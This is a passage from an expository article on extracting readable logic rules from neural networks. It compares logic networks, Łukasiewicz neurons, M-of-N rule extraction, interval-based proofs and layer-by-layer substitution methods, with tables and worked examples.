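| Liver | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% |
| Letter | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| PDAC (pancreatic cancer) | 83.7% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Average of all 20 | 85.5% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

The average gap between ordinary and logic networks is 8.6 points. On six datasets the logic network does better than the ordinary one or trails it by at most three points, but on seven it trails by more than ten.

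None of the four distillation variants raises the average across all 20 datasets by more than one point. The variant with the best average rank, which uses the teacher only while training the connections, leaves the average unchanged. Distillation appears to close about a third of the gap when the best variant is picked for each dataset after the test, but picking this way overstates the benefit.

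The Liver result is more informative because the researchers kept the architecture they had chosen for the plain logic network and changed only the training. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 74.9%, so ordinary training had missed much better rules of the same form. This is a single dataset, but it shows that a logic network can score low even when logic can express the answer.

The search also takes a long time. On a large income dataset, Suh and Jha needed about 13 hours to find and train a logic network with 82.6% accuracy. The ordinary network took about five minutes and reached 85.5%. Distillation without the long search took about three hours and matched the first logic network's accuracy.

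### Neurons that are exactly AND or OR

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, tries to avoid a separate soft version of the logic. The approach uses Łukasiewicz logic, a fuzzy logic in which AND and OR are sums cut off at 0 and 1:

x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x OR y = min(1, x + y)

An ordinary neuron can compute AND and OR exactly if its activation function limits its weighted sum to between 0 and 1 and its weights are all −1, 0 or 1. A weight of 1 includes an input, −1 includes its negation and 0 leaves it out. With p weights of 1 and n weights of −1, the neuron is an AND if its constant is 1 − p, and an OR if its constant is n. For "A and not B", p and n are both 1, so the constant is 0 and the neuron computes max(0, A − B), which is 1 only when A is 1 and B is 0.

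Whole-number weights alone do not guarantee that Leandro's method can extract a neuron's rule exactly. A neuron with three weights of 1 computes AND if its constant is −2 and OR if it is 0. If the constant is −1, the neuron fires when at least two of its three yes-or-no inputs hold. This is a readable M-of-N rule, but Leandro's method has to approximate it with a tree of smaller neurons.

The fuzzy AND also needs care on graded inputs. If three conditions are each 0.6 true, their AND is max(0, 1.8 − 2) = 0. The result is above zero only when the conditions' shortfalls from 1 add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 1.2.

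To make deeper networks possible, Leandro adds a shortcut around each linear layer. A "merge neuron" then adds the layer's output F and input h, both with a weight of 1. The merge neuron computes F AND h if its constant is −1, and F OR h if its constant is 0. Leandro proves that this holds whatever the weights inside F are.

The guarantee covers only the logical connective. If F is 0.37 × age − 0.81 × pulse + 0.6, the merge neuron computes "this sum AND h", and someone still has to interpret the sum. The proof also requires F to stay between 0 and 1, which a linear layer does not ensure. If F is 1.7 and h is 0.2, the merge neuron outputs 0.9, although the output of an AND can never exceed its smaller input.

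### Three ways of reaching whole numbers

Leandro compared three ways of getting the weights to −1, 0 or 1:

- Levenberg–Marquardt is an optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. It searches for a good solution and succeeds only if the weights happen to end up close to whole numbers. Leandro used it with the shortcuts.
- Straight-through training treats weights above 1/3 as 1, weights below −1/3 as −1 and the rest as 0, while it keeps adjusting the unrounded weights in the background.
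- The penalty method trains normally for the first 65% of the run, then adds two penalties. One is proportional to |w| and pushes weights towards zero. The other, w²(1 − w²), is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and largest at about ±0.71.

The table gives the mean accuracy of ten runs on each dataset. The last column counts the Levenberg–Marquardt runs that reached whole numbers, which the other two methods always do.

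| Dataset | Levenberg–Marquardt | Straight-through | Penalty | Runs reaching whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 | 56.5% | 60.0% | 55.8% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-2 | 63.1% | 70.4% | 67.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MONK-3 | 71.4% | 63.2% | 47.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 9 of 10 |
| Mushroom | 66.8% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 6 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 63.2% (not rounded) | 57.2% | 63.2% | 0 of 10 |

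These scores are low compared with those of Suh and Jha's plain logic networks, which reached 79.7% on a heart dataset and 100% on a mushroom dataset, though the versions of the data may differ. On five of the six datasets, all ten runs with the penalty on |w| ended with the same constant answer because the penalty had removed the useful weights.

The shortcuts made whole numbers easier to reach. On the heart data, Levenberg–Marquardt reached whole numbers in nine of ten runs with the shortcuts and never without them. But even when the data came from a known formula, the method often failed to recover it. It recovered "x₁ and (if x₃ then x₆)" in one run out of ten and a slightly longer formula in five.

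### Checking the two showcase formulas

Leandro highlights a formula for MONK-3 with 97.2% accuracy. That figure comes from one run, and the average for the ten runs was 71.4%.

The MONK problems, which Thrun and colleagues published in 1991, concern imaginary robots with six attributes: head shape, body shape, whether the robot smiles, what it holds, jacket colour and whether it wears a tie. There are 432 possible robots. In the definition that the UCI Machine Learning Repository gives for MONK-3, a robot belongs to the class if

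(its jacket is green and it holds a sword) or (its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal)

Leandro's formula, "NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)", names attributes without their values. Only the values "octagonal" and "blue" give the reported accuracy. With them, the formula is the second half of the definition and omits the clause about the green jacket and the sword.

The missing clause matters only for robots with octagonal bodies, because the other clause already covers the rest. These robots can have any of three head shapes, smile or not, and wear a tie or not, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 robots. Getting 12 of 432 wrong gives an accuracy of 97.2%.

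Leandro attributes these errors to the 5% noise in MONK-3 and writes that the formula captures the true rule. But in the UCI data the noise affects only the training labels, and the test set lists all 432 robots with correct labels, so the formula is incomplete. A network could miss the clause because a random sample of 122 robots, the size of the training set, would include only three or four of the 12, along with about six wrong labels.

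The merge neuron also did nothing useful in this network, because both of its inputs carried the same value, y, and "y AND y" is y. The best formula in the experiments is therefore no evidence that merge neurons help build deep readable networks.

The other featured example is a formula for heart disease with five inputs, including blood pressure, maximum heart rate and the number of narrowed vessels. Leandro reports 85.0% accuracy for the formula and says it came from a run of the penalty method. But the results table lists 60.0% for that method on the heart data, with no variation between its ten runs. One run at 85% and nine at 60% would have given a mean of 62.5%.

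The reported rates fit a test set of 60 patients, 36 of them healthy. The formula would then classify 21 of the 24 sick patients and 30 of the 36 healthy ones correctly, an accuracy of 85%, while a network that always answered "healthy" would score 60.0%. However, Leandro gives the size of the test set as 61. The formula may come from a run outside the table, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, users of this method should not expect 85% accuracy.

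### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that, for structured data with meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records, people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where none exists. Once such data has been carefully prepared, she wrote, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. She cited a list of three short rules that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. Her general reason for expecting this is that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

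All 20 of Suh and Jha's datasets are structured, and their logic networks fall 8.6 points short on average. This is evidence against expecting logic networks to match ordinary ones on structured data by default. It is weaker evidence against Rudin, whose examples are small trees, rule lists and scoring systems, which Suh and Jha did not test. Such models are usually found by direct search instead of gradient training. Rudin also accepted that interpretable models can take much more computation and expertise to build, which is consistent with the 13 hours on the income data.

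Her argument also has a practical side, since people can correct a model they can read. Suh and Jha show why one of their networks classified a patient as having hepatitis C. The vote was 8 to 7, and the conditions behind the winning side included low levels of two liver enzymes. Liver disease usually raises both, so a doctor who read these conditions would have good reason to question the classification, whereas an ordinary network would show only the classification.

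### Finding the rules without gradients

If the difficulty lies in gradient training, another way of finding rules should do better on some tasks. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, provide a test. Their method builds a logic formula first and then turns it into a neural network:

1. It estimates how much each input bit matters, using pairs of training examples that differ only in that bit.
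2. It keeps the few most influential bits and takes a majority vote among the examples for each combination of their values.
3. It gives the resulting table to Espresso, a standard program for shortening logic formulas, which returns an OR of ANDs.
4. It repeats these steps on the examples that the formula gets wrong and joins the results with XOR, so that each new formula flips the answers it marks as errors.
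5. It replaces each gate with a few ReLU units. For an AND of r inputs that add up to s, these compute ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r), which is 1 if all inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

The network matches the formula on every yes-or-no input, and the researchers can identify which units carry out each gate. This match does not guarantee that the formula gives the right answer on unseen inputs, and further gradient training can break it. A formula made of up to 20 smaller ones joined by XOR may also be hard to follow.

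The researchers generated random tasks in which only some of the input bits affect the answer. They compared their method with an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth and width, and with Espresso applied to all the bits at once.

| Input bits (relevant bits) | Training examples | Trained ReLU network | Certified network | Espresso on all bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (8) | 1,000 | 91.7% | 84.2% | 96.5% |
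| 15 (8) | 1,000 | 72.7% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| 20 (8) | 4,000 | 99.8% | 76.3% | 100% |
| 23 (8) | 4,000 | 93.2% | 60.7% | 100% |
| 21 (10) | all 2,097,152 | 100% | 90.4% | No result in 3 hours |

The certified network beat the trained one in four of the 11 settings. Its best result was 99.3%, when it could use eight bits at a time and exactly eight were relevant. A designer would not normally know the number of relevant bits beforehand.

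The results for Espresso alone support Rudin's case more strongly. It too produces an explicit rule set, and it matched or beat the trained network in eight of the nine settings where it finished. On these tasks, getting readable rules took more time but didn't sacrifice accuracy. With 23 bits, Espresso needed almost ten minutes, while the ordinary network took about 45 seconds. But these tasks suit logic-based methods unusually well, because the labels contain no errors, the true answer is itself a logic formula, and every input is already a yes-or-no fact.

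### Fewer connections instead of logic

Language models need a different approach because nobody can list the yes-or-no facts that decide the next word of a text. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), kept the ordinary linear layers but forced most of their weights to be zero, so each unit has only a few connections for a person to trace. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit's few units severely damaged performance on its task, which shows that the model depended on them.

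*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two at each layer. They trained the bridges so that the combined model still predicts text well when some layers come from one model and some from the other. This gives people a readable model to study alongside the one they use, but a concept they find in it may correspond to a pattern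 over many units in the ordinary model.

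## How many rules one weighted sum needs

When a unit has only a few connections, a person can trace each of them, but still has to put their combined effect into words. For example, a unit might have four yes-or-no inputs, A, B, C and D, with weights of 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1. It fires if the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold of 3, which is equivalent to a constant of −3. No single input is enough to make it fire, but any two of A, B and C are, because their weights add up to at least 3.9. D never makes a difference. Describing this behavior with ANDs takes three rules, "if A and B", "if A and C" and "if B and C", which can be replaced by the single M-of-N rule "if at least 2 of A, B and C".

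The unit is the same in both cases, and only the rule language (the set of forms a rule may take) differs. The difference in the number of rules hardly matters with four inputs, but it grows very quickly as inputs are added.

### Majority, parity and the sums in between

Suppose a unit has 21 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 10.5. It fires when at least 11 inputs are on, which is a single M-of-N rule. In DNF, the same condition needs 352,716 ANDs, one for each way of choosing 11 inputs out of 21.

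No equivalent DNF is shorter. Consider a pattern with exactly 11 inputs on. Some AND has to match it, and that AND must require all 11 inputs, or it would also match a pattern with only ten on. It therefore cannot match any other pattern with exactly 11 on, so each of the 352,716 patterns needs its own AND. A unit with 31 inputs has only ten more weights but needs 300,540,195 ANDs.

Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on, is hard for a different reason. Changing any input changes the answer, so an AND can't leave any input out. With ten inputs, half of the 1,024 patterns are odd, and DNF needs 512 ANDs of ten conditions each. A language that can combine M-of-N conditions needs only five rules: "at least 1 but not 2", "at least 3 but not 4", and so on. A language with XOR needs one. (No single weighted sum can compute parity, so a network needs hidden units for it.)

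Many weighted sums fall between these cases. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit that fires when

5.1 × (how many of B, C, D, E hold) + 3.5 × (how many of X, Y, Z hold) > 10

Two from the first group are enough, and so are one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. This takes three rules with M-of-N conditions, or 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules that use only AND.

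| What the rules must express | ANDs in the shortest DNF | Rules with M-of-N conditions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Exactly 2 of 6 | 15 | 1 |
| The seven-input sum above | 19 | 3 |
| Parity of 10 | 512 | 5 |
| Majority of 21 | 352,716 | 1 |

The majority example flatters M-of-N rules, because all its weights are equal. If the weights can take any values, few sums reduce to a single M-of-N rule, even when the rule may include negated conditions:

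| Yes-or-no inputs | Different functions a weighted sum can compute | Functions a single M-of-N rule can express |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 104 | 56 |
| 4 | 1,882 | 218 |
| 5 | 94,572 | 812 |
| 6 | 15,028,134 | 2,918 |

(Both counts include "always" and "never".) M-of-N rules are therefore useful only if training tends to produce groups of similar weights or a method can force the weights into groups without doing much damage.

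### The SUBSET search

The older way of reading a unit is to look for every combination of inputs that is sure to switch it on. Saito and Nakano described such a method in 1988 and Fu another in 1991. Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version, SUBSET, as a baseline for comparison. For each hidden and output unit, it works as follows:

1. It searches the links with positive weights for sets whose weights add up to more than the threshold.
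2. For each of these sets, it searches the links with negative weights for the smallest sets that would bring the total back down to the threshold or below.
3. It writes a rule under which the unit is on if everything in the positive set holds and no negative set holds in full.

Suppose B, C and D have weights of 2, E has a weight of −2 and the threshold is 3. B and C add up to 4, but E would lower the sum to 2, so the rule is "B and C and not E". The other two pairs give similar rules. All three add up to 6, which stays above the threshold even when E lowers it to 4, so the fourth rule is "B and C and D". Towell and Shavlik noticed that such lists often follow a simpler pattern, which here is "at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E".

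The search is also slow because, as Duch notes in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. A unit with links from all 228 inputs of the promoter network has more than 10⁶⁸ subsets to search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got over 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik instead capped the number of rules.

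*A review of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (2009) describes a faster search called COMBO, which sorts the weights by size so it can skip testing many combinations. But no search order helps with the majority unit, because any exact method that writes ANDs has to write all 352,716 of them.

### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, treats links with similar weights as interchangeable. It has six steps, shown here on the unit with weights 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1.

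1. **Cluster the weights.** The algorithm starts with every link in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other. This puts 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 in one group and leaves 0.1 alone.
2. **Average them.** Each link takes the average weight of its group, so the first three weights become 2.0.
3. **Drop the groups that don't matter.** The large group can contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6, and adding 0.1 never carries the total across 3, so D goes. The algorithm also tests each remaining group on the training examples, by setting its contribution to zero, and drops it if no example needs it.
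4. **Refit the biases.** Backpropagation retrains the thresholds while the weights stay fixed. The activation function is made steeper for this step, so that units behave more like switches.
5. **Write the rule.** The unit is on if 2.0 × (how many of A, B and C hold) > 3.
6. **Simplify.** The result is "at least 2 of A, B and C". If a rule would split into more than five simpler ones, the algorithm leaves it in its weighted form.

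Whether a group of weights affects a unit's output depends on the threshold as well as on the weights themselves. Towell and Shavlik use a unit with three weights of about 6.1, four of about 1.1 and a threshold of 10.9. One large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5, so the algorithm can drop the small weights without changing the unit's behaviour. If the threshold were 10.4, the small weights would sometimes determine whether the unit activates.

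Averaging weights can lose information that refitting cannot restore. Suppose a unit has weights of 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4 and a threshold of 2.95. It switches on when the first input is active with either of the others, but not when only the last two are active, because their weights add up to 2.9. After averaging, all three weights are 1.5 and every pair adds up to 3.0. No threshold can then separate the last pair from the other two, so the extracted rule will be wrong about at least one pair.

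### What the KBANN experiments found

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on KBANN networks, which start out as hand-written rules. They used the promoter data and 1,000 of the 3,190 splice-junction examples. They ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, each time dividing the examples into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the rest.

On unseen examples, the accuracy of MofN's rules did not differ significantly from that of the networks on either task. SUBSET's rules were significantly worse on both. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity only on the training examples:

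| Agreement with the network | Promoters, SUBSET | Promoters, MofN | Splice junctions, SUBSET | Splice junctions, MofN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 87% | 99% | 86% | 93% |
| When the network was right | 90% | 98% | 87% | 95% |
| When the network was wrong | 24% | 10% | 38% | 31% |

The 99% is probably a mistake, since an average of 98% and 10% cannot be higher than 98%. The bottom row matters more for understanding a network's errors. MofN's rules seldom repeated those errors, so they described the network well mainly where it was right.

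SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the biologists' original ones and about as many conditions, though MofN's were counted before the simplifying step, which can split one rule into several. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SUBSET, because Towell and Shavlik chose its caps to keep the rule sets to a reasonable size, and they say copying a network more closely takes many more rules.

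MofN's short rule sets were not easy to read either. In the set Towell and Shavlik print for promoters, eight rules describe the two sites where a protein binds to the DNA. Five of the eight are still weighted sums, with up to four different weights each. The researchers call the set "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network's 3,000 links.

M-of-N rules may also suit this task unusually well. Towell and Shavlik point out that a protein can bond with DNA at several places, and a promoter can work if enough of these bonds form. They had seen the same pattern in SUBSET's output, where three of the promoter rules together amounted to "2 of 3" and a group of others came close to "3 of 7".

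They tested the method on the first two MONK problems, where the true rules are known. These problems concern the same 432 imaginary robots as MONK-3. They gave KBANN slightly wrong rules, trained the networks and checked whether extraction recovered the true ones. The second problem, "exactly two of six conditions hold", needs 15 ANDs but only one rule in M-of-N form. For the first problem, MofN recovered the true rules from four of five corrupted versions and added some useless conditions in the fifth. For the second, networks started from seven of the 15 corrupted versions could not learn the training data. Whenever MofN's rules classified every robot correctly on this problem, they were the true rules.

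In all but one of the cases that Towell and Shavlik plot, MofN's rules became perfect with fewer training examples than the network needed. The networks had picked up chance patterns through many small weights, and extraction removed those weights. This helps a user who wants accurate rules, but the rules leave out part of what the network does.

### Units that are half on, or have no name

Both methods assume that every unit is almost fully on or off. If the inputs in the first example are hidden units, they may have values in between, and the rule "at least 2 of 3" can then be wrong. With A at 1 and B and C at 0.4, the sum is 2.1 + 0.76 + 0.8 = 3.66 and the unit fires, although only one of the three counts as on. With A and B at 0.6 and C at 0, the sum is 2.4 and the unit stays off, although two count as on.

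Towell and Shavlik did not consider this assumption very restrictive, because a steeper logistic curve pushes most units towards 0 or 1. It is more restrictive for newer activation functions. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so even a weight of 0.1 can carry the sum past 3 if the input reaches 40. The gated neurons in current language models can also have strongly negative outputs, so a negative weight on one can switch the next unit on. SUBSET and MofN assume that a negative weight can only lower the next unit's input.

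Both methods also assume that training roughly preserves the meaning of each unit. KBANN makes this plausible by giving each unit a name and a few large weights. KBANN also makes the weights easier to cluster, since they start at 4, −4 or close to 0. In an ordinary network, the weights start at random and need not form groups. If they are spread evenly from −3 to 3, as many as 25 groups can remain at least 0.25 apart, and a rule with 25 different weights is hardly simpler than the unit.

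Even when the weights form neat groups, the conditions in a rule have no names if the code is distributed. In the driving example, rotating the code by 45 degrees produced one unit that detects "pedestrian without a red light" and another that detects "pedestrian or red light". With hundreds of features, most units would have no such short description. MofN could still return the rule "at least 2 of hidden units 4, 9 and 17", which correctly describes one unit in terms of others but would not help a driver understand the network's decision.

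KBANN networks can develop the same problem. Towell and Shavlik found that if the original rules lack a term that the task requires, training alters existing units to compensate, and their names become misleading. Adding hidden units lets the network represent the missing term, but those units have no names.

Some researchers change the network to suit the extraction method. Thrun noted in 1994 that extracting rules unit by unit works best with few links and on-off activations. He added that several approaches enforce both through special training, starting weights or architectures. Setiono's later M-of-N method, for example, adds a penalty that prunes links during training. The rules then describe a network built to be easy to read, so this approach doesn't help with one already in use.

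### Hard to write down and hard to find

Researchers often describe rule extraction as NP-hard, usually citing a 1996 workshop paper by Golea. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, summarises Golea's result as showing that "in many cases" extracting rules from a trained network and learning them directly from data are both NP-hard. This summary does not specify the networks or the form of the rules, but it suggests that learning rules directly from data would not avoid the difficulty.

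Checking a rule for a single weighted sum is easy. To test whether "A and B" guarantees that the unit fires, one sets every other input to the value that lowers the sum most and checks whether the total is still high enough. But a single sum can require very many rules, as majority does, and fast algorithms for NP-hard problems would not reduce that number.

If a network has a hidden layer, even determining whether it ever fires can be hard. Any list of requirements such as "A or not B or C" and "not A or B or D" can be turned into a network with one hidden unit that computes the OR in each requirement and an output unit that computes the AND of them all. This network fires only when an input meets every requirement. If no such input exists, the network's shortest DNF is empty. Otherwise it contains at least one AND. A fast method for finding the shortest DNF would therefore solve the satisfiability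 problem, which is to decide whether all the requirements in such a list can be met together, and which was the first problem proved NP-complete. The same argument applies to a list of single M-of-N rules, so using them instead of DNF doesn't remove the difficulty.

This argument covers exact rules for every possible network with one hidden layer of on-off units. It leaves several possibilities open:

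- A particular trained network may be easy. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can simply try all 1,048,576 patterns.
- Approximate rules may be easy to find. If a network fires on one pattern in a million, the rule "never" is right 99.9999% of the time on evenly spread inputs, though it misses the only case in which the network fires.
- A restricted design may allow fast extraction. Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, use a constrained type of network from which they can extract AND rules in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

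Bologna and Hayashi's design can be used for any classification task, including majority. The number of ANDs that majority needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so no polynomial-time method can list them all when there are many inputs. On such tasks, rules extracted in polynomial time will be wrong for some combinations of input values.

### Exact, short or familiar

Some units need a very long set of AND rules to describe them exactly. A richer rule language shortens the set but makes each rule harder to read. El Mekkaoui and colleagues include "oblique" rules among the established forms, with conditions such as "if 2.1A + 1.9B + 2.0C + 0.1D > 3". One oblique rule can describe any on-off unit exactly by copying its weights, but that rule is no easier to understand than the unit itself.

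Ordered rule lists are harder to interpret than they look. Bologna and Hayashi point out that every "else if" implicitly negates all the conditions before it. The tenth rule in a list may show two conditions, but it applies only if none of the first nine rules did. An unordered set is usually longer, but a person can check each of its rules separately.

The remaining option is to approximate the unit, and the rule language matters here too. Suppose a designer allows 300 AND rules to approximate a unit that fires when at least 11 of its 21 inputs are on. Each AND of 11 conditions covers 1,024 input patterns, so together the rules cover at most 29% of the patterns on which the unit fires. If all patterns are equally likely, the 300 rules agree with the unit at most 65% of the time, while the single rule "at least 2 of the first 3 inputs are on" agrees with it 63% of the time.

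That one rule looks much more accurate if real inputs are lopsided. When 18 of the 21 inputs, at random positions, are all on or all off and the other three are the opposite, the same rule agrees with the same unit 96% of the time.

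## Carrying rules through hidden layers

A driver can't use a rule about unnamed hidden units until someone replaces the units with things a driver can see. Decompositional methods therefore try to eliminate the hidden units from the rules. One way is to propose a rule about the inputs and use the network's weights to prove it. The other is to write rules from each layer to the next and substitute them into one another until only the inputs remain.

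### Proving a rule with intervals

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1994) describes a method of proof called validity interval analysis. The method gives every unit an interval that its activation must lie in, so units don't need individual meanings and can be partly active.

Take a logistic unit whose net input (the weighted sum plus the constant) is 3a + 3b − 4c − 2, where a, b and c lie between 0 and 1. The proposed rule is "if a and b are at least 0.8 and c is at most 0.2, then the unit is on", where "on" means an output above 0.5. The proof works by contradiction:

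1. Assume that the rule fails, so its conditions hold but the output is at most 0.5.
2. Turn the output interval into an interval for the net input. A logistic output is at most 0.5 exactly when the net input is at most 0.
3. Find the smallest net input that the conditions allow. This is 2.4 + 2.4 − 0.8 − 2 = 2.0, which gives an output of 0.88.
4. Compare the two. The net input cannot be both at most 0 and at least 2.0, so no counterexample exists and the rule is true.

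Step 3 carries intervals forwards, from inputs to outputs, but the method also carries them backwards. If a and b are at least 0.8 and the output is at most 0.5, then 4c must be at least 4.8 − 2 = 2.8, so c is at least 0.7. Every counterexample therefore has c at 0.7 or above, and the rule's last condition can be relaxed to "c is below 0.7".

In a whole layer, several units constrain the same inputs at once, which makes the intervals too hard to work out in one's head. Thrun used linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The algorithm passes forwards and backwards through all the layers, and the intervals can only shrink. If an interval becomes empty, that proves the rule for every input that meets its conditions, including untested ones.

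If no interval becomes empty, the rule may still be true. Refuting it requires proving the opposite conclusion for some of the same inputs. One search strategy starts with a general rule, such as "everything is safe", and splits it into narrower rules whenever the proof fails. Another starts with a rule that covers a single example and widens its conditions as long as the proof succeeds.

### What separate intervals miss

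Suppose two hidden units both copy an input x, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but tracking a separate interval for each unit allows a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. In a simple case, the backward step corrects this. Suppose an output unit fires only when the first copy exceeds the second by more than 0.5. A counterexample to the rule that the unit never fires would need the first copy above 0.5 and the second below it. Both equal x, so this is impossible and the method proves the rule.

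With two such pairs, the backward step no longer helps. Suppose two more hidden units copy a second input y, and the output unit fires if the two differences add up to more than 0.5. The total is always 0, so the unit never fires. But the intervals allow either difference to be as large as 1. Whatever value one copy has, the other pair could still make the unit fire, so no interval shrinks and the method cannot prove that the unit never fires.

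Splitting the ranges of x and y into quarters helps. If each input stays within one quarter, neither difference can exceed 0.25, so the total cannot exceed 0.5. Sixteen proofs, one for each combination of quarters, are therefore enough. With a third pair, the same approach would need six pieces per input and 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 proofs.

Thrun acknowledged that the method is too cautious because it treats the layers of weights independently. It can miss correct rules, though it never accepts a wrong one. This matters most for the networks the method was made for, because units that share a concept tend to vary together, and giving each unit its own interval discards that information.

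*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the size of the effect with networks trained on MAGIC, simulated telescope data in which the task is to tell gamma rays from other cosmic radiation. The paper tried to prove, using interval methods, that small measurement errors could not change an answer. With errors of up to 5% of each measurement's standard deviation, the proof succeeded for 12.4% of the inputs with an ordinary ReLU network and 16.0% with the paper's own network design. It succeeded for 42.7% with rules extracted from the second network, which need only one step from input to condition.

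When they added random errors of the same size instead, the rules were still correct 98.4% of the time and matched the network's output 96.4% of the time. Random errors seldom hit the worst case, but a gap this wide suggests that much of the problem comes from the intervals rather than the network.

### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested his method on a network trained on 8,192 examples to predict where the tip of a five-jointed robot arm ends up. A setting of the joints is unsafe if it would drive the tip into the table the arm stands on. He repeatedly picked a random setting that no rule covered yet and widened it into the largest range of settings he could prove safe or unsafe.

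| Rules extracted | Share of joint settings covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(The article's text puts the number of rules needed for half the settings at 11, which doesn't fit these figures.)

Some of the rules were very general. One classifies the arm as safe if its second joint is at most 90.5° and its third at most 27.3°, regardless of the other three joints, and it covers 17.1% of all settings. Such rules come from deep inside the safe region. Rules near the boundary cover much smaller areas, because each rule describes a box with straight sides and the boundary is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the region completely.

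Thrun doubted that every network can be described by rules that are both compact and accurate, writing that "neural networks are their own best description." But he did extract compact rules for the MONK problems from the originally published network weights, so his method does not always produce long lists. It requires many runs of linear programming, which can be slow.

### Clustering the activations

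The alternative is to describe the hidden units first and remove them afterwards. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, did this for networks with one hidden layer:

1. Train the network with a penalty that keeps weights small. Then remove weak links and retrain, for as long as accuracy stays above a chosen level.
2. Group each hidden unit's activations into a few clusters and replace every activation with its cluster's average. If accuracy suffers, use narrower clusters.
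3. List every combination of cluster values, compute the network's answer for each, and sum up the list in rules.
4. Write rules that say which inputs produce each cluster value.
5. Substitute the rules from step 4 into those from step 3.

In their main example, the network had to sort 1,000 imaginary people into two groups. Group A consisted of people under 40 with salaries of 50,000 to 100,000, people from 40 to 59 with 75,000 to 125,000, and people of 60 or over with 25,000 to 75,000. Pruning left 17 of the network's 386 links, with seven inputs and three hidden units. The hidden units' activations, which could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, fell into three clusters for the first unit, two for the second and three for the third. Three rules were enough to pick out which of the 18 possible combinations (3 × 2 × 3) meant "group A".

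One of these rules required the second unit to be at 0 and the third at −1. The inputs could produce the 0 in one way and the −1 in two, so substitution turned the rule into 1 × 2 = 2 rules. One of the two could be removed because it applied only to people who were both under 40 and at least 60. The final four rules and a default matched the true definition exactly. C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, needed 18 rules for the same task.

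But the comparison gave NeuroRule an advantage, because Lu and colleagues had cut the salaries into steps of 25,000 and the ages into steps of ten years before training, so every threshold in the true definition was already a boundary between two inputs. C4.5 had to find the thresholds itself, and put one at 98,469 instead of 100,000. On eight such tasks, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three and less accurate on four. On a task that also involved education, one of NeuroRule's five rules was wrong for about 22% of the people it matched. The researchers report no fidelity figures or running times, only that NeuroRule takes longer than C4.5.

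Step 3 also limits the size of the network. With 20 hidden units and three clusters each, the list would have about 3.5 billion rows.

### Substituting through many layers

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended the approach to deeper networks. The method first trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from the activations in the last hidden layer, using tests such as "is unit 2 above 0.5?". Each test then becomes a yes-or-no target for another tree, which predicts the result from the layer below, and so on down to the inputs. This avoids listing every combination, because a tree tests only the units it needs. Finally, the algorithm merges the rules from each layer by substitution and deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

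The merging is where the rules multiply. Take the rule "if unit 1 is above 0.6 and unit 2 is above 0.5, then class A". If the layer below can satisfy the first condition in four ways and the second in three, one rule becomes 4 × 3 = 12. Now suppose that every rule has two conditions and that the layer below can satisfy each condition in three ways:

| Substitutions | Rules | Conditions per rule |
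|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 729 | 8 |
| 3 | 4,782,969 | 16 |

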